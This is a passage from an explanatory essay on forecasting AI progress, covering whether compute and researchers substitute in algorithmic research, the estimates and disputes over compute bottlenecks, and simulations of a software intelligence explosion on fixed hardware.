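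Sutton also objects that a language model's parameters don't change while people use it, so it can't learn from what happens. The low scores on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 seemed to support him strongly, but GPT-6 Astra then did far better without any change to its parameters during the games. A model can therefore learn a lot within one session from the notes it keeps. No one knows whether this can replace permanent learning over months of work.

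If permanent learning needs a new method, developers are building up a hardware overhang for it. If larger models with longer memories can achieve it without one, the ability should improve gradually.

### Whether ideas are scarce again

In his interview with Patel, Sutskever divided the recent history of AI into periods. From 2012 to 2020 researchers tried many ideas, and from about 2020 to 2025 they mostly scaled up one of them, pre-training. He thinks companies liked this recipe because it was a low-risk way to invest, whereas the results of research are uncertain. Now that text is running out and models are already huge, he expects a return to research, "just with big computers". He thinks a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything.

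Sutskever gives examples of two different kinds of missing idea. One is a better value function, which estimates partway through a problem whether an attempt is going well, so that training needn't wait for the final answer. He says that developers can do anything without a value function that they can do with one, only more slowly, so compute can substitute for this idea. He also thinks that today's models generalise dramatically worse than people do because they lack a more fundamental principle of learning. If he is right, finding that principle could cause a jump in progress.

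Sutskever added that showing such ideas work doesn't require the largest computers. According to him, no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs, equivalent to perhaps two of today's. Patel replied that the Transformer became the standard design only after researchers had validated it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. A small experiment can therefore be enough to discover an idea but not to show that it will keep working at larger scales.

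The results of 2026 don't yet settle the matter. A hundredfold increase in training compute takes more than three years at the usual pace, and less than one year has passed since the interview. Progress hasn't visibly stalled for lack of ideas, but developers were adding new methods as well as compute, so research could have been the main source of progress. The chip shortage in 2026 suggests that developers still considered compute a constraint, and not only ideas, though they may be wrong about its value.

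## Compute and researchers in the search for new algorithms

If AI is short of ideas again, as Sutskever thinks, a developer can look for more by hiring researchers, buying chips for experiments or running AI systems that do research. How far these can replace one another depends on the second stage of production, where researchers and experiment compute produce new algorithms. The degree of substitution matters most if AI takes over the research, because the supply of researchers could then grow a thousandfold within months while the number of chips hardly changed.

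### The research equation

Whitfill and Wu describe the search for better algorithms with an equation that economists use for research in general:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta \, A^{\varphi} \, F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

The left side is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency, *A*, improves. *K* is experiment compute, *L* is research labour, and *F* combines them into a single measure of research effort using the constant-elasticity formula. The constant *θ* (theta) sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent *λ* (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work. If *λ* is 0.6, doubling research effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

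The exponent *φ* (phi) describes how past discoveries affect the next one. If *φ* is 1, a constant research effort improves algorithms by the same percentage every year. If *φ* is below 1, each further percentage point takes more effort, because researchers have already used the easier ideas. According to Cunningham and colleagues, *φ* is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so steady progress there takes ever more research effort.

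AI could differ from those industries because better algorithms might supply the extra researchers. Suppose that an AI can do everything a human researcher does, and that each copy takes *c* units of compute to run. If a developer has *H* human researchers and uses *K*_inf of inference compute to run AI ones, its research labour is:

$$L = H + \frac{A \, K_{\text{inf}}}{c}$$

When *A* doubles, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who then improve *A* further. Forecasters call the result a software intelligence explosion if this loop makes progress faster and faster on fixed hardware. To find out when that happens, divide the research equation by *A*, which gives the growth rate of efficiency:

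$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta \, A^{\varphi - 1} \, F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

Growth is explosive if the right-hand side keeps rising as *A* rises. Whether it does depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between experiment compute and researchers.

If σ is below 1, research effort *F* approaches a ceiling set by the fixed stock of chips, so the growth rate rises only if *φ* is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, *F* is *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1−*γ*), where *γ* is now the weight of experiment compute in research. Since *L* eventually grows in proportion to *A*, *F*^*λ* grows with *A*^((1−*γ*)*λ*). If σ is above 1, chips set no ceiling and *F* eventually grows in proportion to *A*, so *F*^*λ* grows with *A*^*λ*.

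The last column of the table applies these conditions to *φ* = 0.75, *λ* = 0.6 and *γ* = 0.5, the central guesses in Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's forecast *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025).

| σ | Condition for explosive growth | Change in growth rate each time *A* doubles |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | *φ* > 1 | falls by 16% |
| 1 | *φ* + (1−*γ*)*λ* > 1 | rises by 3.5% |
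| above 1 | *φ* + *λ* > 1 | rises by 27% |

Under the same assumptions about how quickly ideas run out, progress can therefore slow down, accelerate slightly or accelerate rapidly, depending only on σ. Whitfill and Wu consider an explosion plausible if σ is above 1 but not if it is below 1. If φ were above 1, even a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find hard to believe.

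However, the equation holds the supply of experiments fixed, and better algorithms may reduce the compute each experiment needs. If doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers, both inputs to *F* double, so *F* doubles for any σ. The condition for an explosion is then *φ* + *λ* > 1, even if the two inputs are complements.

More efficient algorithms don't let researchers run more experiments if they need to test their ideas at nearly the scale of the latest models. A more efficient algorithm reduces the compute needed for a trial run, but developers also use it to make the latest models more powerful. If they keep training those models with as much compute as before, and each useful trial has to use a tenth of that amount, they can run no more trials than before.

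### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how companies changed their compute per employee as compute got cheaper relative to wages. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wage data came from financial statements where possible, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. Compute prices came from the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using.

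Measuring experiment compute in FLOP gave a σ of 2.58. Measuring it in near-frontier experiments, meaning the number of runs as large as a company's own training runs that its experiment compute could support, gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a σ of 0 would make researchers and near-frontier experiments perfect complements.

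The two estimates describe the same purchases in different units. FLOPs became far cheaper relative to researchers' time, and companies bought so many more that compute took a larger share of spending, as it would if FLOPs and researchers were substitutes. But training runs grew faster than the price of a FLOP fell, so a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. Companies still spent a larger share on compute, as they would if experiments and researchers were complements.

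Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on experiment compute, so both estimates depend on a rough assumption about it. They started from a report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company and year. A different but constant ratio wouldn't change σ, but both estimates could be wrong if the ratio has changed a lot over time.

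The assumption is a bigger problem for the second estimate. It makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same in every year, although this is one of the two inputs whose response to prices the estimate is meant to measure. The regression also controls for training compute, and experiment compute in the data is training compute divided by three, so experiment compute cancels out of the estimate of σ. The estimate then depends only on whether companies with a given amount of training compute employed fewer people when wages rose relative to the price of chips. They didn't, but this doesn't show how many experiments they ran.

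Later evidence doesn't fit Whitfill and Wu's ratio of spending on experiments to spending on final training runs. Final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues count the rest as experiments, which puts the ratio at about nine to one, 27 times the one Whitfill and Wu used. Much of the gap may come from definitions, because the rest includes more than trial runs. A figure for one year also can't show whether the ratio has changed, but it does show how uncertain the ratio is even in the best-documented year.

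The first estimate is fragile too. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers σ from 2.58 to 1.49. Calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89, which Whitfill and Wu describe as qualitatively similar, although their conditions for an explosion change when σ falls below 1. Companies also had a reason to buy more compute per employee regardless of prices, because they had learned that larger training runs produce better models. The study therefore gives little reason to favour either regime.

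Experiments inside AI companies would give better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, or at least asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. According to Forethought, AI researchers interviewed for the AI 2027 scenario guessed that they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. If so, 1% less compute would slow a researcher by only about 0.2%, but people may be poor judges of the effect of such a large cut.

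### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

Epoch AI acknowledged that nobody had measured σ for AI research, so it used Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch argued that a similar value in AI research would end a software-driven burst of progress before efficiency had improved tenfold. In Forethought's research note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson reconstructs the argument with a *ρ* of −0.4, which limits progress to about six times today's pace. He thinks *ρ* is more likely between −0.2 and 0, which would raise the limit to 32 times or higher.

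He argues, in part, that the manufacturing estimates are a weak guide. They usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an influx of AI researchers would change it by several orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust −0.4, but it doesn't imply a higher value, since the bottleneck in AI could also be worse than in manufacturing.

Davidson also points out that σ tends to be higher over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise their work within weeks. But they would probably have to test a new way of doing research, and thinking faster doesn't shorten a training run. The long-run estimates also come from economies where capital keeps growing, whereas the number of chips in this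 scenario is fixed.

The manufacturing figures measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer ones. A survey that Davidson cites asked eight AI researchers to imagine that everyone at their company was as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast. If they are right, the best human talent alone would reach Epoch's ceiling, so the ceiling must be too low. However, the best researchers may seem so productive partly because companies give them more chips. The formula also treats one researcher who is ten times as good as equivalent to ten ordinary ones, so a large benefit from talent is evidence against the formula rather than for a particular *ρ*.

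Davidson next argues that research needs experiments rather than compute itself, and that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world has enough compute to run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute. If near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it apparently hasn't.

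This is good evidence against a σ near 0, which would mean that more researchers couldn't make up for the lost experiments at all. It is weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same period. A slowdown could also be hard to see if older scale-dependent algorithms became more valuable as compute grew.

Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and finds that about half could have been developed with no more compute than GPT-2's training run used. Among the innovations that needed substantial compute, the requirement doubled each year. Frontier training runs grew faster, so these innovations needed a shrinking fraction of a run's compute. But a requirement that doubles every year would soon become a bottleneck if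 the supply of chips stopped growing. The catalogue also leaves out the compute developers spend on ideas that fail.

Davidson's most direct argument is that the ceilings on speed are implausibly low. With unlimited AI researchers, a laboratory could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of its software. He considers a maximum speed below 10 times today's implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. If compute and labour have equal weights, this counts against a *ρ* much below −0.2. But with a weight of 0.3 on compute, even a *ρ* of −0.4 gives a ceiling of about 20. His intuition is therefore mainly about the ceiling rather than *ρ*, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe the ceiling is low.

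Finally, he argues that a burst needs only one route that a shortage of compute doesn't block. AI researchers might extrapolate from tiny experiments, improve the software around existing models or generate better data. A METR experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that today's AI agents exhaust at least one such route quickly. The agents tried to speed up training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, and their returns diminished much faster than those from human labour. More capable agents might get further, so this is weaker evidence about a future burst than about today's agents.

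The disagreement over *ρ* matters a lot even before anyone reaches a ceiling. With equal weights on compute and researchers, a thousandfold increase in researchers on a fixed stock of chips speeds up progress about 5 times if *ρ* is −0.4, 10 times if it is −0.2 and 32 times if it is 0. Davidson regards the difference between −0.2 and 0 as minor at this stage, though the speed-up already differs threefold. He gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could raise effective compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

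### Whether AI already speeds up its own progress enough

Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) take a different approach, which doesn't require choosing a formula for how AI, people and chips combine. They ask whether an improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a larger improvement next time. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three quantities is above 1:

1. the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve for each 1% increase in research effort;
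2. the proportional increase in research effort from one more point of AI capability;
3. the number of capability points gained from a given proportional improvement in algorithms.

They put the first quantity, the growth in algorithms relative to the growth in research inputs, at about 1, because both have grown roughly threefold a year. The third is the gain in capability from better algorithms, which they measure on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A tenfold improvement in algorithms is worth 15 points on the index, or 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm used in the calculation. The second quantity, the gain in research productivity per point, therefore has to be more than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research more than about 15% more productive.

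The available evidence suggests an effect of about 9% per point. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, compared with no clear benefit when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Spread over the 16 points between that model and Opus 4.8, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Total research effort also rises by less than engineers' productivity, because research uses chips as well as people.

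However, 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the gain per point would be 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Companies would have little reason to make such a shift if it didn't help, but this growth is a measure of how much they use AI, not of how much faster they make discoveries.

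The threshold is as uncertain as the measurement, so it is unclear whether 9% is enough. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, and research inputs still grow threefold, the return to research doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, which Anthropic would already exceed. If algorithms improve only about twofold a year, as the index's steep slope implies, the threshold rises to about 24%.

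The calculation also holds the number of chips fixed. When better models earn more revenue, developers can buy more compute for training and experiments. This second feedback loop could relieve a compute bottleneck, but only as fast as factories and power companies can supply new data centres.

### Growth spurts

Even if AI passes the threshold, the acceleration may not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and show how this could produce temporary "growth spurts".

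Suppose training has two parts, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that part ten times as efficient, total compute falls from 100% to 55%, so training as a whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Even if AI makes that part infinitely efficient, training as a whole becomes only twice as efficient. Progress therefore speeds up while AI is reducing the compute used by the first part, then stalls once only the other part's compute remains.

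A spurt can also end because one part of the system reaches its limit. If software already uses 50% of a chip's theoretical capacity, research can at most double that. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures, which take more resources to test.

Anyone tracking algorithmic efficiency could easily mistake a spurt for the start of an explosion. The twofold gain in the example equals about six months of compute growth. If AI achieved it in one month, the pace would look extraordinary, but several past insights have each produced a larger total gain.

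Acceleration may also be limited to certain kinds of work. The feedback loop depends on AI getting better at research on algorithms, which doesn't guarantee that it gets better at other work. AI could make rapid progress in coding and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, while improving at its usual pace in jobs where success is harder to judge.

### Efficiency and capability

The research equation also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that if this were true, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates improvements in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from improvements in efficiency, how much it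 gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

An intelligence explosion on fixed hardware requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough, because the slower of the two determines how fast research can accelerate. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but people still have to finish the rest before research can advance. Improving only capability lets AI take on more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so each task gets less compute.

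Tadepalli measures efficiency and capability each as a return to research, and both returns have to be above 1. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, because efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of AI companies has grown almost as fast. The estimate for capability is 3.45, based on METR's time horizons and the distribution of task lengths in its tests. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across the published range of evidence, both returns were above 1 in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of them.

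The capability estimate looks too high. It implies that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. At the recent rate of one doubling every 131 days, AI would take over about 92% of the remaining work each year, which is hard to reconcile with companies that were more than doubling their staff. But capability would become the tighter constraint only if the estimate were more than three times too high.

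Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out experiment compute, so it can't help settle the dispute between Epoch and Davidson. It shows that efficiency might not improve fast enough to sustain an explosion even if compute for experiments were never scarce. It would be most useful to measure how quickly the compute needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance is falling, because that rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the model's result.

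### Jumps on fixed hardware

If researchers and experiment compute are complements, the arrival of AI researchers speeds up progress once, up to the limit set by compute, and the pace of insight then depends on how fast compute grows. If the supply of chips stopped growing, algorithmic progress would gradually slow too. Another jump would require a sudden increase in chips, such as a new data centre, which outsiders could see coming. If the two are substitutes, a developer could get a burst of new algorithms from the chips it already has, and tracking chip sales would give no warning.

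Davidson and Houlden of Forethought estimated the size of such a burst with a simulation that holds compute constant and assumes the borderline case, a σ of 1. It begins when a developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They guess that this would immediately make software improve 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8. Later progress depends on the returns to research and on how far software can improve before it reaches fundamental limits, which they put at 6 to 16 factors of ten away.

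The table shows the share of simulations in which software alone produced a given amount of progress, measured in years at AI's recent overall pace.

| Progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden ask readers not to trust the exact numbers, which rest on a long chain of judgements. For the returns to research, they start from computer vision, where efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They raise this to 4 because software improvements also make AI more capable and post-training adds further gains. They then lower it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would have no new scales of hardware to explore, and finally to 1.2 because ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates only if the result is above 1.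 If they had lowered the figure to 2 instead of 3 to account for experiment compute, the same proportional cuts afterwards would have given about 0.8, and progress would slow after the initial boost.

The assumption about σ also matters a great deal. Software supplies half of normal progress in their model, so three years of overall progress in one year, the smaller burst in the table, requires software to improve six times as fast as usual. Under Davidson's version of Epoch's argument, the ceiling on software's speedup is just below six, so that burst would be impossible. With a *ρ* of −0.2, the smaller burst would still be possible, but the ceiling would make ten years of progress in one year much harder to reach.

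Other forecasters have been more cautious. In an August 2025 METR survey, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Forethought's, because Forethought assumes that AI has already automated the research.

By AI Impacts' method, three years of progress in one year would be a discontinuity of two years, and ten years of progress in one would be a discontinuity of nine, just short of a moderate one. Either would still give people far less time than usual to prepare. The change might be less abrupt than the simulation suggests, because weaker AI systems would have sped up research and found some of the easier improvements first, but Forethought tested a version in which automation arrives gradually and got broadly similar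 results. If many of the new algorithms are scale-dependent, their full benefit would also come only with more training compute.
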